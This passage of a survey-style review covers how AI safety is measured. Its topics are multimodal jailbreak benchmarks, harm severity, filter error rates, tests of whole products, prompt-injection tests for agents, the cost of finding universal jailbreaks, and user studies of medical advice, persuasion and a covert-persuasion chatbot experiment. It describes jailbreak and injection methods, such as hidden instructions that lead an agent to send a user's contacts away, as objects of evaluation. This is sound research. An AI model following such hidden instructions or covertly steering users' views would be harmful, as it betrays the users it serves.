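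*Lingua-SafetyBench* (Shi, Shao and colleagues, 2026) divides 100,440 image-text pairs in ten languages by whether the danger is mainly in the picture or mainly in the text. Models tended to fail more often in widely used languages when the danger was in the picture, and in less widely used ones when it was in the text. Each language has translations of the same requests, so the comparison between languages is fair. But the picture half and the text half contain different requests, so a higher failure rate in one half would not show that pictures are more or less dangerous than text.

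### Do images weaken safety?

Kumar, Jena and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Text*, report that models that almost never failed on text requests failed more than 75% of the time when the same requests arrived in altered images. The researchers, from the AI security company Enkrypt AI, used 1,900 prompts across their image and audio tests, with GPT-4.1 as the judge. Only Meta's Llama 4 models failed more than 75% of the time, and only on requests about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear dangers. On general harmful requests, the highest rate for Llama 4 was 40.8%. GPT-4o and GLM-4.5V had peak rates between 17% and 24%.

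*Red Teaming Multimodal Language Models* (Van Doren and Ford, 2025) found that text-only prompts were slightly more effective at eliciting harmful answers than prompts with a picture. Twenty-six experienced testers wrote 363 pairs of prompts. Both prompts in a pair used the same strategy, but only one included a picture. Seventeen raters graded the answers from 1 (not at all harmful) to 5 (extremely harmful), without knowing which model had written them or whether the prompt had included a picture. Refusals counted as harmless. The raters agreed well, with a Krippendorff's alpha of about 0.80, where 1 means perfect agreement.

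*Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs* (Ford, Van Doren and Dix, February 2026) added results for the next generation of models, using the same prompts and 12 raters. The table shows the attack success rates.

| Model | With a picture | Text only |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 9% | 30% |
| GPT-5 | 27% | 26% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 5% | 12% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 19% | 20% |
| Pixtral 12B | 61% | 63% |
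| Pixtral Large | 50% | 60% |
| Qwen VL Plus | 47% | 31% |
| Qwen Omni | 35% | 33% |

Only Qwen VL Plus was much less safe with pictures than with text. In the GPT and Claude families, text attacks worked better than picture attacks against each family's older model. The difference almost disappeared in the newer model, mainly because picture attacks succeeded more often.

The change between generations may partly reflect who rated the answers. *Same Model, Different Weakness* (Ford, Van Doren and colleagues, May 2026) apparently reused the newer models' English answers but kept only nine of the 12 raters, to match a panel of nine Mexican Spanish speakers. GPT-5's English rate fell from about 27% to 18%, and Claude Sonnet 4.5's from 19% to 11%. The February paper reported that both families had become less safe, while the May paper reported that Claude was about the same as before and GPT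 had improved from 19.2% to 14.7%. However, the 14.7% includes Spanish answers, and GPT's improvement in English was only about one point.

If these rates are shares of individual ratings, the three omitted raters must have marked about half of GPT-5's answers as harmful. A different panel rated the older models, so a difference of several points between generations could come from the raters.

The comparison between pictures and text is more reliable because the same people rated both. With nine raters, GPT-5's two rates were still about one percentage point apart, and Pixtral Large was still ten points worse on text. Across both languages, attacks succeeded 26.0% of the time with text and 24.4% with pictures, and the statistical analysis showed no clear overall difference.

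Differences in the prompts probably explain much of the conflict with Kumar and colleagues. They compared plain text with disguised requests in images, so their result combines the effect of the image with the effect of the disguise. Van Doren and Ford used the same strategy in both versions. GPT-4o, which both studies tested, rarely failed on Kumar and colleagues' plain text but failed 30% of the time on Van Doren and Ford's text, which used a jailbreak strategy. Some of that difference may come from the kinds of harm covered or from the raters, since even a "mildly harmful" answer counted as a successful attack. But MMJailBench also found that wording mattered most.

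The human-rated prompts also provide little evidence about dangers that only a picture reveals. In 211 of the 363 prompts with pictures, the harmful request was in the text and the picture was harmless. Only 63 paired a harmful picture with harmless text. The drop in safety was clearer in CSR-Bench and in the pilot by Xiao and colleagues, where the model had to get essential information from the picture. Separate results for the 63 pairs would be a good test of whether this need explains the clearer drop. The May paper only partially supports that explanation, because prompts with harmful pictures were more effective in Spanish than in English but had no clear advantage overall.

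The choice of models explains why the 2025 figure was so high, since the human-rated studies did not include Llama 4. The effect of the judges is harder to estimate. Measuring it would require GPT-4.1 and the human raters to grade the same answers.

Adding a picture does not seem to weaken safety in general, but the risk is greatest when the model has to find the danger in the picture or work it out from the picture and text together. These findings may not hold for current models, because even the newest models in the human-rated studies, such as GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, are more than a year old.

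### Degrees of harm

An attack success rate counts a mildly harmful answer the same as one that could kill someone. In MME-Safety, Shi and colleagues grade harm from 0 to 10, where 1 to 3 is minor and reversible, 4 to 6 is irreversible but non-lethal, and 7 to 10 is lethal or catastrophic. They report the share of answers that are harmful and the average severity of those answers. Multiplying the two gives the average severity per request, which is closer to NIST's definition of risk.

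| Model | Harmful answers | Average severity when harmful | Average severity per request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL 235B | 11.3% | 6.1 | 0.69 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 11.9% | 4.8 | 0.57 |
| Llama 3.2 Vision 11B | 14.7% | 6.1 | 0.90 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 34.4% | 6.0 | 2.07 |
| DeepSeek-VL2 | 55.6% | 6.8 | 3.79 |

Qwen3-VL gave harmful answers slightly less often than Claude Sonnet 4, but Claude's harmful answers were less severe, so Claude scores better on the measure that combines frequency and severity. The size of the difference means little, because the severity grades are not proportional to harm. A catastrophe graded 10 is far more than five times as bad as a minor harm graded 2.

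Average severity can also rise when a model gets safer. Suppose a model gives nine harmful answers with a grade of 2 and one with a grade of 8, so the average is 2.6. If its developer eliminates the nine milder answers, the average rises to 8. Average severity therefore needs to be reported with the rate of harmful answers.

Models in this test were most likely to give harmful answers to the least serious requests. The rate was 30.6% for requests graded 1 to 3 and about 23% to 24% for the rest. Models also misunderstood some requests. When the text was harmless by itself, the share of relevant answers fell from 93% with the most explicit pictures to 50.8% with harmless-looking ones. Some models may have avoided a harmful answer only because they misunderstood the question.

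Tests can also record what kind of answer the model gave, rather than just pass or fail. *MUSE* (2026), a platform for testing models with several kinds of input, counts step-by-step harmful instructions as compliance even if they come with a disclaimer. It counts an answer that discusses the ethics but gives no usable instructions as an indirect refusal.

### Sound and video

Each input can be harmful or harmless by itself, so each new kind of input doubles the number of combinations. Text and a picture give four, and adding a sound recording gives eight. *Multi2AV-Safety* (2026), a benchmark for systems that generate video with sound, sorts requests by whether all, some or none of the inputs are harmful by themselves. In the last group, the inputs are harmful only in combination.

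The simplest control for a speech test is to give the model the same words in writing. *Evaluation of Audio Language Models for Fairness, Safety, and Security* (2026) found that Phi-4 tended to give more toxic answers to speech and Qwen2 gave more toxic answers to text, but the differences were small.

Kumar and colleagues tested both plain and altered speech. On requests about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear dangers, plain speech succeeded 25% of the time against the audio version of GPT-4o and 19% against Gemini 2.5 Pro. Altering the sound raised the rate for GPT-4o to 74%. For general harmful requests, most alterations succeeded less than 10% of the time, so an average across subjects would have hidden the weakness on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear requests.

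The safety of models' responses to spoken requests also varies by type of harm. *Safety for Whom?* (2026) tests assistants that see the world from the user's point of view, as smart glasses would. With audio input, the unsafe response rate of one model, MiniCPM-o 4.5, was 9.2 percentage points below its own average for physical harm, but 7.1 points above it for privacy and 8.4 above it for psychological harm. MMJailBench likewise found that models were safer on physical harm than on privacy. The results differed on financial harm, where most models in the audio test had a below-average unsafe response rate, while economic harm was among the weaker areas in MMJailBench.

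Reading a written prompt aloud leaves out much of what sound can convey, such as a smoke alarm in the background that could change the right answer to an innocent question. *MCBench* (2026) pairs pictures with sounds. Its results suggest that the sounds added little useful information for judging safety, though that may depend on which sounds the benchmark includes.

A video can show a danger that depends on the order of events. For example, if someone heats a pan of oil and then leaves the house, no single frame may look alarming. *MUSE* makes its test videos by combining an image of the written prompt with a spoken version of it. These videos can test whether a model treats a request differently when it arrives as video, but not whether the model would recognize the danger of the unattended pan.

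## Testing whole applications

A model's safety score describes how the model behaved under the conditions of the test. A developer who builds a product around the model changes those conditions, so measuring the product's safety requires testing the whole product.

### Why a model's score does not carry over

A bank might build a chatbot on a model that did well on a public benchmark. It then writes standing instructions, trains the model further on past conversations (fine-tuning), connects it to a library of documents, adds a filter and lets the chatbot make payments. Each step can change how often the chatbot fails. *Measuring What Matters*, from Singapore's government technology agency, cites studies in which fine-tuning on harmless data weakened a model's safety training and retrieving documents made models less safe. Small changes to the standing instructions could also make a model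 less safe.

Adding a filter to a model should lower its failure rate, while adding tools mostly changes the consequences of a failure. The same model can therefore have a different failure rate in each product built on it. The chatbot Grok, for example, has behaved differently on X and in its own app. Benchmarks rarely include filters or tools, probably because there are too many possible combinations to test.

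### A framework for testing real chatbots

The Singapore framework starts with a list of risks chosen to suit the application. A maker of aircraft parts may worry little about hateful text, but a wrong technical answer could be dangerous. For a companion chatbot, the priorities might be reversed. The agency's list has three groups: undesirable content such as hate or self-harm, specialized advice (legal, financial or medical), and political content. A government chatbot should decline to say whether two medicines are safe together, while testers would skip the medical tests for a biology tutor.

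The tester next writes the test prompts. Each should target one risk and use the language of local users, which in Singapore includes Singlish, a colloquial form of English. The wording has to be unambiguous. "How to beat someone", for example, could mean hurting them or winning against them at chess. The prompts should range from plain requests to jailbreaks. The tester then sends them to the application through its interface, without examining the application's internal parts, and has a judge label the answers. The safety score is the share of answers that are safe.

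The agency tried this on two chatbots before their public launch, using 1,600 basic prompts and 33,600 harder ones made by inserting the basic prompts into jailbreak templates. The chatbots responded quite differently because they were set up differently. A language model worked best for judging whether they had refused. The tests revealed problems that the developers could fix before launch. But the agency published no scores, so outsiders can't tell how far apart the chatbots were. The harder prompts amount to 21 versions of each basic prompt, so they provide less evidence than 33,600 independent prompts would.

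The framework often treats refusal as the safe response, even where a careful answer would do no harm. This makes sense for a shop's refund chatbot that receives a message about suicide, since it should not be counselling anyone. But it also rewards over-refusal, so the framework recommends measuring usefulness separately. It also notes that a poor score need not rule out a launch, because requiring users to log in may deter attacks. However, a login requirement does not protect an honest user from bad medical advice.

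The pilot tested single messages, although people usually have conversations. OpenAI tested its ChatGPT agent on a new set of longer conversations representative of real use. NIST goes further by having people use the products in its application tests.

### What a filter's error rates mean in use

Like a judge, a filter has a true positive rate, for the unsafe items it blocks, and a false positive rate, for the harmless ones. The effect on users also depends on how common unsafe requests are. In the invented product from the chain of factors, 50,000 of 10 million requests were risky. Suppose its filter for incoming requests has a true positive rate of 90% and a false positive rate of 1%:

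| | Risky requests | Harmless requests |
|---|---|---|
| Received | 50,000 | 9,950,000 |
| Blocked | 45,000 | 99,500 |
| Let through | 5,000 | 9,850,500 |

The filter is wrong about only one harmless request in a hundred, but more than two thirds of the requests it blocks are harmless. The share of blocked items that are truly unsafe is the filter's precision:

precision = unsafe items blocked / all items blocked

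Here, 45,000 of the 144,500 flagged requests are risky, or 31%. To raise that share to 50%, the developer would have to cut the false positive rate to about 0.45% without missing any more risky requests.

Even a tiny error rate produces many errors in a widely used product. According to OpenAI's *Introducing Images 2.6* (2026), people create 4 billion images a week with the company's tools. At that scale, a filter that wrongly blocked one harmless image in a thousand would block about 4 million a week.

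False alarms are especially serious when platforms search for sexual images of children, because an innocent person may be accused. *OpenAI's Model Card is a Great Step Forward for Child Safety* (Rodriguez, Matias and colleagues, 2026) explains that platforms have relied on a few classifiers whose makers disclosed little about their accuracy. Without error rates, a platform can't estimate how many of its alerts will be false. In November 2026, OpenAI released a classifier for this purpose along with details of its evaluation, which Rodriguez and colleagues call a rare move.

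### Filters for text, images, audio and video

*Omni-UBench* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models as filters on 183,977 samples from 37 earlier datasets. Seven were general-purpose models instructed to act as filters, and eight were trained specifically for the job.

The filters caught an average of 86% of harmful requests in text, 89% in images and 90% in audio, but only 42% in video alone. They caught 93% when text and sound accompanied the video, perhaps because the words made the danger easier to detect. They caught an average of only 39% on SIUO, the benchmark of questions and pictures that are harmless separately but dangerous together.

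The table's first column of figures gives the share of SIUO's dangerous pairs that each filter caught, and the other three show false alarms. For the third column, the researchers paired harmless pictures with wording typical of jailbreaks, such as a request for detailed steps. For the last, they replaced the pictures in unsafe requests with blank ones.

| Filter | Dangerous pairs caught | Ordinary picture questions blocked | Harmless pictures with suspicious wording blocked | Blank pictures blocked |
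|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiMo-V2.5 | 58% | 1% | 25% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 71% | 2% | 37% | 0% |
| GuardReasoner-Omni-7B | 73% | 21% | 74% | 0% |
| Qwen2.5-Omni-3B | 69% | 93% | 79% | 99% |
| MultiGuard | 51% | 0% | 84% | 79% |
| OmniGuard-7B | 8% | 3% | 3% | 0% |

Qwen2.5-Omni-3B caught 69% of the dangerous pairs, but it blocked nearly everything else too. Of the 15 filters, MultiGuard scored best against jailbreaks, but it wrongly blocked most requests even when there was nothing in the picture, which suggests that it was reacting to the wording. OmniGuard-7B rarely raised a false alarm but missed almost all the dangerous pairs.

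Extra training did not solve this. When Wang and colleagues trained Qwen3-Omni-30B as a filter, its score against jailbreaks rose by 21 points out of 100, but its average score on the two tests for false alarms fell by 12. In *The Boy Who Cried Wolf*, Shi, Yin and colleagues (2026) found that attackers can also cause false alarms deliberately, by altering harmless pictures so that filters block people who use those pictures.

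About 78% of the samples in Omni-UBench are unsafe, far more than in ordinary use. On that mix, the filter with a true positive rate of 90% and a false positive rate of 1% would have a precision of 99.7%, compared with 31% in the invented product. The benchmark uses the F1 score for several of its datasets, and this score also depends on the mix because it combines precision with the true positive rate. A developer can estimate a filter's precision in a product from its true and false positive rates and the product's own share of unsafe requests, but only if the test samples resemble what users send.

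### Why stage-by-stage rates cannot be multiplied

An output filter may catch a smaller share of a model's unsafe answers than of the unsafe texts in a benchmark. Suppose that a model gives 10,000 unsafe answers and that the filter caught 90% of the unsafe texts in the benchmark. If the filter also catches 90% of the model's unsafe answers, 1,000 will reach users, but if it catches only 60%, 4,000 will.

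To see how, suppose that three quarters of the benchmark's texts are blatant and the rest are disguised. The filter catches all the blatant texts and 60% of the disguised ones:

0.75 × 100% + 0.25 × 60% = 90%

But the model has already refused every blatant request, so all 10,000 of its unsafe answers respond to disguised ones. The filter catches 60% of these answers, and 4,000 get through. It catches the same share of disguised cases as it did in the benchmark, but it no longer receives any blatant ones, which are easier to catch.

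For the chain of factors, the tester therefore has to measure the share of this model's unsafe answers that the filter misses. This means running the filter on those answers rather than using a miss rate from someone else's collection of unsafe text.

How much a second filter helps depends on whether it misses the same unsafe answers as the first. Two filters that each miss 10% of unsafe answers will together miss 1% if their mistakes are independent, but still 10% if they miss the same ones. Filters trained on similar data may well share some of their mistakes. A determined attacker makes this worse by searching for requests that get past every layer at once.

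### An image product with its safeguards on

*Mind the Mitigation Gap* (2025) argues that companies should report results both before safeguards are applied, to show what a model could do, and after, to show whether the safeguards work. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* comes close to doing this for an image generator. The product can refuse a request before it reaches the generator, check the input text and pictures, and check the finished picture before anyone sees it. OpenAI tested this system with prompts it designed to produce forbidden pictures, and sorted the results into safe pictures, blocked cases and unsafe pictures that a user would have seen.

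The table gives some of the results for the Sunburst model. The last column is the number of blocked cases divided by the sum of blocked and unsafe cases.

| Category | Safe picture | Blocked | Unsafe picture shown | Share of unsafe cases blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All prompts | 77.0% | 21.9% | 1.09% | 95% |
| Sexual | 10.4% | 89.1% | 0.52% | 99% |
| Violence and gore | 83.1% | 16.3% | 0.64% | 96% |
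| Self-harm | 76.6% | 22.3% | 1.13% | 95% |
| Abuse | 72.9% | 25.4% | 1.69% | 94% |
| Wrongdoing | 86.9% | 10.2% | 2.86% | 78% |

In the finished product, wrongdoing is a greater concern than sexual content, although the share of safe pictures alone would make sexual content look the most worrying and wrongdoing a minor concern. At these rates, 10,000 unsafe sexual cases would lead to about 60 unsafe pictures on users' screens, and 10,000 cases of wrongdoing to about 2,200. Applying the overall figure of 95% to either category would give 500. Nudity may be easier for a filter to recognize than a picture that helps someone commit fraud.

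The blocked cases may include requests that the product refused before making a picture, and some of those requests might have produced safe pictures. The generator's own unsafe rate is therefore at most about 23%, and the true shares in the last column may be lower than shown.

Flare, a second model in the same product, made safe pictures more often than Sunburst (79.4% against 77.0%) but showed unsafe ones more often (1.41% against 1.09%). The difference in unsafe pictures may be due to chance, but the results show how a generator that looks safer by itself could be part of a less safe product.

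No unsafe pictures got through in the extremism category. The percentages for that category are consistent with a test of only 39 prompts, in which case the true failure rate could still be as high as 7%. The card also doesn't report how often the product blocks harmless requests, so readers can't tell how much the protection inconveniences ordinary users. OpenAI released a newer version, Images 2.6, in November 2026.

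### Agents that read web pages, screenshots and files

An agent that reads other people's material can run into a prompt injection. To test for this, testers hide an instruction in a web page, screenshot or file and give the agent an ordinary task, such as comparing hotels. They then check whether it carries out the hidden instruction, for example by sending the user's contacts to a stranger. They can report the result in two ways:

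per-attempt rate = hidden instructions carried out / hidden instructions the agent encountered

per-task rate = tasks with at least one hidden instruction carried out / tasks containing hidden instructions

Suppose an agent does 100 tasks and encounters five hidden instructions in each. If it follows 20 of the 500 instructions, the per-attempt rate is 4%. The per-task rate is 20% if those failures occurred in 20 different tasks, but 4% if they all occurred in the same four. A user cares about the per-task rate, because following one instruction can be enough to cause harm. An attacker who plants one instruction on a popular page can use the per-attempt rate to estimate that about 400 of every 10,000 agents that read it will follow it.

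Testers also have to decide what counts as carrying out an instruction. An agent might start writing the email, then ask the user for permission to send it. By recording both the first step and the final result, testers can tell an agent that resisted the attack from one that a safeguard stopped in time. Agents that never open the page, or can't read the small print in a screenshot, should not get credit for resisting an instruction they didn't see.

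Injection tests, like filter tests, need harmless cases. Web pages legitimately tell visitors to enter a code or accept a form, and an agent that ignored all such instructions would be safe from injection but unable to do many tasks. A good test therefore also measures how many tasks the agent completes with and without an attack.

### Measuring what an attack costs

If a test counts an attack as successful when any of ten attempts works, it rates a model that complies on the first attempt as no less safe than one that complies only on the tenth. *Risk Under Pressure* (Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues, 2026) uses this example to argue for measuring an attacker's effort. Computer security has long done so, because an attacker with enough time and money can break any defence, and what matters is whether the attack is worth it.

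The simplest measure, from *TRACE* (2026), is:

cost per success = average spending per harmful goal / attack success rate

If an attacker spends an average of $2 per goal and succeeds 10% of the time, each success costs $20. If a new filter raises the spending to $3 and cuts the success rate to 1%, each success costs $300, or 15 times as much. *Beyond Attack Success Rate* (2026) keeps the success rate but gives less weight to attacks that needed more queries. The resulting score is convenient, but evaluators must choose how much to discount each query, and a few extra queries would hardly deter a determined attacker.

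Ehghaghi and colleagues measure the effort of an attack by the computation it requires. On three sizes of the open-weight model Qwen2.5, one common attack succeeded 99%, 98% and 94% of the time within ten queries. The computation needed to reach a 50% success rate nearly tripled from the smallest model to the largest. Part of that increase occurs because a larger model uses more computation for every answer, whether or not it is harder to break. The computation needed also varied up to fivefold between types of harm within a single model, so an average can hide the types that take much less computation to elicit.

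In July 2026, the non-profit organization FAR.AI published a leaderboard that gives the cost in dollars. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) describes how it works. The researchers tested four leading models through their providers' programming interfaces, so the results reflect the effects of the providers' own filters. The harmful requests covered five areas: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosive, and cyber threats. The researchers assembled 1,000 jailbreaks at random from a collection of known components, and an expert assembled 500 more.

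They looked for "universal" jailbreaks, which work on at least 75% of the requests in an area. To save money, they first tried each jailbreak on eight requests per area. They tried those that worked on at least half of these on 24 new requests, then tried the ones that passed that round on all 72. The main cost figure is the amount spent on the random search divided by the number of universal jailbreaks it found.

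| Model | Found by random search | Found with expert guidance | Cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | over $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | over $14,000 |

The last two figures are lower limits, which the researchers calculated with the same rule used for a run of clean trials. They depend on how long the researchers searched as well as on the models, so they can't show which of the two models is safer. FAR.AI cautions in its announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, that finding no universal jailbreak does not certify a model as secure.

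Timm and colleagues also calculated the cost in a more elaborate way, for an attacker who stops after finding one jailbreak:

cost ≈ price per attempt × jailbreaks tried before one works × attempts per jailbreak

This version counts ten variations on one idea as less of a weakness than ten different ideas. The median across the five areas is $164 for Grok 4.5 and $393 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. For an attacker who skips the cheap first round, the medians rise to $925 and about $3,300. The ranking stayed the same whichever assumptions the researchers used, so it is more trustworthy than the dollar amounts.

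The automated judge probably made all four models look safer than they are. In a check against human labels, it wrongly flagged 2.3% of failed attacks but missed 23.6% of successful ones. If those rates applied to every jailbreak, correcting for them would raise a measured success rate of 75% to about 98%. The researchers argue that such errors don't affect the comparison between models. But they checked the judge on earlier Claude and GPT models, and the 200 answers sampled from those models contained no successful attacks, so the judge's miss rate on the two models that came out best is unknown.

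The prices also assume that the attacker already has FAR.AI's tools, so they exclude the labour of building them. The test did not include attacks that adapt to a model's responses, which can work better against well-defended systems but cost more to run. The researchers also did not check whether the harmful answers were accurate enough to use. An attacker who can choose between models can pick whichever capable one is cheapest to attack, so making one product expensive to attack may only send the attacker to another.

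## Studies with human users

A test of a finished product still ends with an output on a screen. The person looking at the screen may notice that the answer is wrong, ignore it, or act on it, and researchers can find out which only by studying people. The best studies randomly assign people either to use the AI or to manage without it, and then compare the two groups:

effect = average outcome with the AI − average outcome without it

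The comparison group is essential because people also misjudge symptoms, write insecure code and change their minds without any help from AI.

### Medical advice with and without users

In a randomized study, *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model's score predicts how well its users will do. Doctors wrote ten cases, including a brain haemorrhage, gallstones and a common cold. For each case, participants had to choose one of five levels of care, from looking after themselves to calling an ambulance, and name the conditions they had considered. The researchers randomly assigned 1,298 UK adults to get help from one of three chatbots (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+) or from any source they would normally use at home. Most of this last group used a search engine or went straight to a trusted website.

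When the researchers gave the cases directly to the models, the models named at least one relevant condition 94.9% of the time and chose the right level of care 56.3% of the time. People using the same models named a relevant condition less than 34.5% of the time and chose the right level of care less than 44.2% of the time. People without a chatbot chose the right level of care about as often and named a relevant condition more often. The models' own score on conditions would therefore have been a poor forecast of how often their users named one.

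The scoring probably exaggerates the gap between models and users in identifying conditions. An answer counted as correct if it included any relevant condition, with no penalty for wrong ones, so a longer list was more likely to count as correct. Users listed only 1.33 conditions on average. The level of care is the fairer comparison because it had a single right answer. The gap there was smaller, and for Llama 3 it could have been due to chance.

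In the transcripts, the models mentioned a relevant condition in 66% to 73% of conversations, compared with 91% to 99% when they had the full case. In 16 of 30 conversations that the researchers read closely, the user's first message left out something important, and the user added more symptoms later in only seven of those. Users also failed to pick out the good suggestions. About 34% of the conditions that the models suggested were correct, compared with about 39% of those in the users' final answers. Two users described a brain haemorrhage in very similar words, but one was correctly told to seek emergency care and the other was told to lie down in a dark room.

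Bean and colleagues also tried two substitutes for a study with people. The first was a set of medical exam questions about the same conditions, on which models sometimes scored above 80% where their users scored below 20%. The second was a simulated patient, a model that played the user. Simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, far more often than real people. They also struggled with different cases than people did, so a tester could not estimate people's scores by subtracting a fixed amount from the simulated score.

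### NIST's three-level pilot

NIST's ARIA program (Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI) tests the same application in three ways. According to NIST's *ARIA Pilot Evaluation Plan* (2024), model testing confirms claimed capabilities, red teaming stress-tests the application, and field testing examines how people engage with it in regular use. *Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)* (Amironesei, Godil and colleagues, 2025) reports that five organizations submitted seven applications for the pilot. NIST published detailed scores for three of the applications as examples.

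Each application had a harmless task that stood in for a more serious risk. A TV guide had to discuss series without revealing spoilers, which represented private or dangerous information. A meal planner had to respect people's diets, as a stand-in for problems with personalization such as harmful bias. A travel planner had to avoid stating false information confidently.

In model testing, an engineer ran scripted prompts, such as a request for a hamburger recipe for someone with coeliac disease. Red teamers tried to make the applications break their rules, for example by getting the meal planner to include an allergen. Field testers used the applications to plan a meal or a trip, or to read about a series, then filled in a questionnaire. Expert annotators labelled 508 dialogues from the pilot.

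The results for each application are scored from 0 to 10, where a higher score means more risk. NIST warns against comparing the applications, because each combines a different model with a different task, and the scores don't account for measurement uncertainty. The table should therefore be read only down the columns.

| | Travel planner | TV guide | Meal planner |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Model testing** (experts' labels only) | 0.72 | 2.29 | 6.30 |
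| Red teaming: experts' labels | 3.52 | 3.75 | 3.74 |
| Red teaming: testers' answers | 2.24 | 3.34 | 3.05 |
| **Red teaming** | 2.88 | 3.55 | 3.39 |
| Field testing: experts' labels | 3.06 | 3.58 | 3.56 |
| Field testing: testers' answers | 1.67 | 5.00 | 2.03 |
| **Field testing** | 2.36 | 4.29 | 2.80 |
| **Overall** | 2.88 | 4.29 | 6.30 |

Several NIST researchers explain the calculation in a separate paper on "measurement trees", *Branching Out* (Greenberg, Hall and colleagues, 2025). Individual answers are the leaves, and each level above summarizes the scores below it. For the meal planner's model testing, experts judged whether the application worked as claimed (9.00), responded to the request (7.00), broke a rule (5.33), gave out-of-date information (4.24) and would leave a user dissatisfied (5.95). The mean of these five scores is 6.30.

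Red teaming and field testing each have two branches, one for experts' labels and one for testers' answers. The meal planner's field score is the mean of 3.56 and 2.03, or 2.80. The overall score is the highest of the three levels, so the meal planner gets 6.30 however well it does with people. Taking the maximum keeps good results at one level from hiding bad results at another. It also means the overall score can come from the least reliable level, and Greenberg and colleagues note that the meal planner's high scores came from small samples.

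The tree uses means except for field testers' answers, where it takes the median of the questions. The TV guide's five scores were 5.00 for unhelpfulness, incompleteness and dissatisfaction, 1.67 for inaccuracy, and 0 for revealing spoilers. Their median is 5.00 and their mean is 3.33. With the mean, the field score would be 3.46 instead of 4.29, and red teaming would become the TV guide's worst level. The individual scores are also more informative than the total. The TV guide did worse in the field than in model testing largely because testers found it only moderately useful, even though they gave it the best possible score on spoilers.

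The meal planner showed the opposite pattern, scoring 6.30 in model testing and 2.80 in the field. Greenberg and colleagues suggest that users may have missed problems that the experts noticed, that the model may handle isolated scripted prompts badly, or that the prompts may not resemble real use. Users' oversights are unlikely to explain most of the gap, because experts also labelled the field dialogues, and their average score in the tree was only 2.84 on the five questions they had used in model testing. The scripted prompts are a more likely cause, since some begin with phrases like "Actually, this is what I meant", which make little sense without an earlier message.

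Experts were unable to determine whether an application had broken a rule in 111 of the 741 labels on this question, or 15%. They answered "yes" in 185 and "no" in 445. Another 223 labels had no answer because of the annotator's response to an earlier question. The violation rate is 25% if the undecided labels count as "no" and 40% if they count as "yes". In a smaller set of labels that NIST describes as calibrated, it was 18%.

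The questionnaire also asked field testers whether they trusted the application and could rely on it, and how likely they were to cook the meal or take the trip. These questions come closest to measuring whether people would act on a bad answer, but the published risk scores do not include the responses. The pilot therefore shows how people rated the applications but little about what they would have done next.

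### Noticing insecure code and fake pictures

Two early trials with programmers seem to disagree about how much AI assistants affect the security of code. In *Do Users Write More Insecure Code with AI Assistants?* (Perry, Srivastava and colleagues, 2022), participants with an assistant wrote significantly less secure code across a variety of security-related tasks than those without one, and were more likely to believe their code was secure. Gustavo Sandoval and colleagues had people write a program in C, and the group with an assistant produced only 10% more security bugs than the control group, according to *Using AI Assistants in Software Development* (2024), a study of how professionals use these tools.

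The choice of tasks probably explains much of the difference. Perry and colleagues chose five security-related tasks in three languages, so a bad suggestion was likely to create a vulnerability. In C, people make many memory errors without any help, which leaves less room for an assistant to make things worse. *Using AI Assistants in Software Development* also cites a 2023 test in which 27.25% of an assistant's suggestions were insecure, but without a human baseline this figure is weak evidence of the effect on users.

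Both trials are out of date because their participants used assistants that suggested short pieces of code, while a coding agent can write a whole project that its user never reads. The overconfidence that Perry and colleagues observed is a more lasting finding because it affects whether anyone checks the code. A new trial could give programmers an agent's code with a known flaw and record whether they inspect it, find the flaw and fix it before release.

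With pictures, the equivalent question is whether people can tell generated images from real ones. Experimenters usually show a mixture of both and ask which is which. When half the pictures are generated:

accuracy = (share of generated pictures called fake + share of real pictures called real) / 2

If half the pictures in a test are generated, someone who calls every picture fake will catch all the generated ones but be right only half the time, the same as guessing. In 2022, Sophie Nightingale and Hany Farid found that people telling real faces from generated ones had an average accuracy of 48%, while those given training and feedback averaged 59%. In 2025, Microsoft researchers reported 62% in an online quiz with a wider range of pictures and about 12,500 participants. The two studies used different pictures and participants, so the higher figure doesn't show that people have improved.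 Image generators have also advanced since both experiments.

People are probably even worse at noticing fakes in ordinary life, since nobody has told them to look for any. But recognizing a fake doesn't always prevent harm. A fake nude picture can humiliate its subject even if everyone who sees it knows it is fake, so people's accuracy at spotting fakes is more relevant to fraud and propaganda than to sexual images.

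### Changing people's opinions

The largest recent experiments with users concern persuasion. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), people rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, chatted about it by text with an AI or a person, and then rated their agreement again. The researchers didn't tell them which they were talking to. A control group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic.

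Compared with the control group, ordinary people moved opinions by 4.7 points, professional canvassers by 6.9, elite debaters by 8.3, and the AI systems by about 13. Speed seems to account for much of the AI's advantage. It wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When the researchers limited the AI to replies of human length and speed, it did no better than debaters who had received extra coaching.

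In another experiment, Hackenburg and colleagues also measured what people did, by letting each participant give some of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Talking to the AI raised the average donation by about 21 pence, compared with about 7 pence for talking to a professional canvasser. This is real behaviour, but giving up a few pence is a much smaller commitment than changing one's vote or donating regularly.

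Most of the effect on opinions had faded when the researchers contacted participants again five to ten months later. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the effect of human persuaders had fallen from 7.3 to 0.4, too little to distinguish from zero. Neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new donation.

All these people had agreed to discuss the topic. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested covert persuasion during general chatbot use. They recruited 3,160 registered voters from three US states to use a general-purpose chatbot. After four weeks, they secretly instructed it to argue against some users' views on universal basic income, a regular payment from the government to everyone, whenever the subject fitted the conversation. Other users kept an ordinary chatbot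 for the same eight weeks, and some of them then had one openly persuasive conversation.

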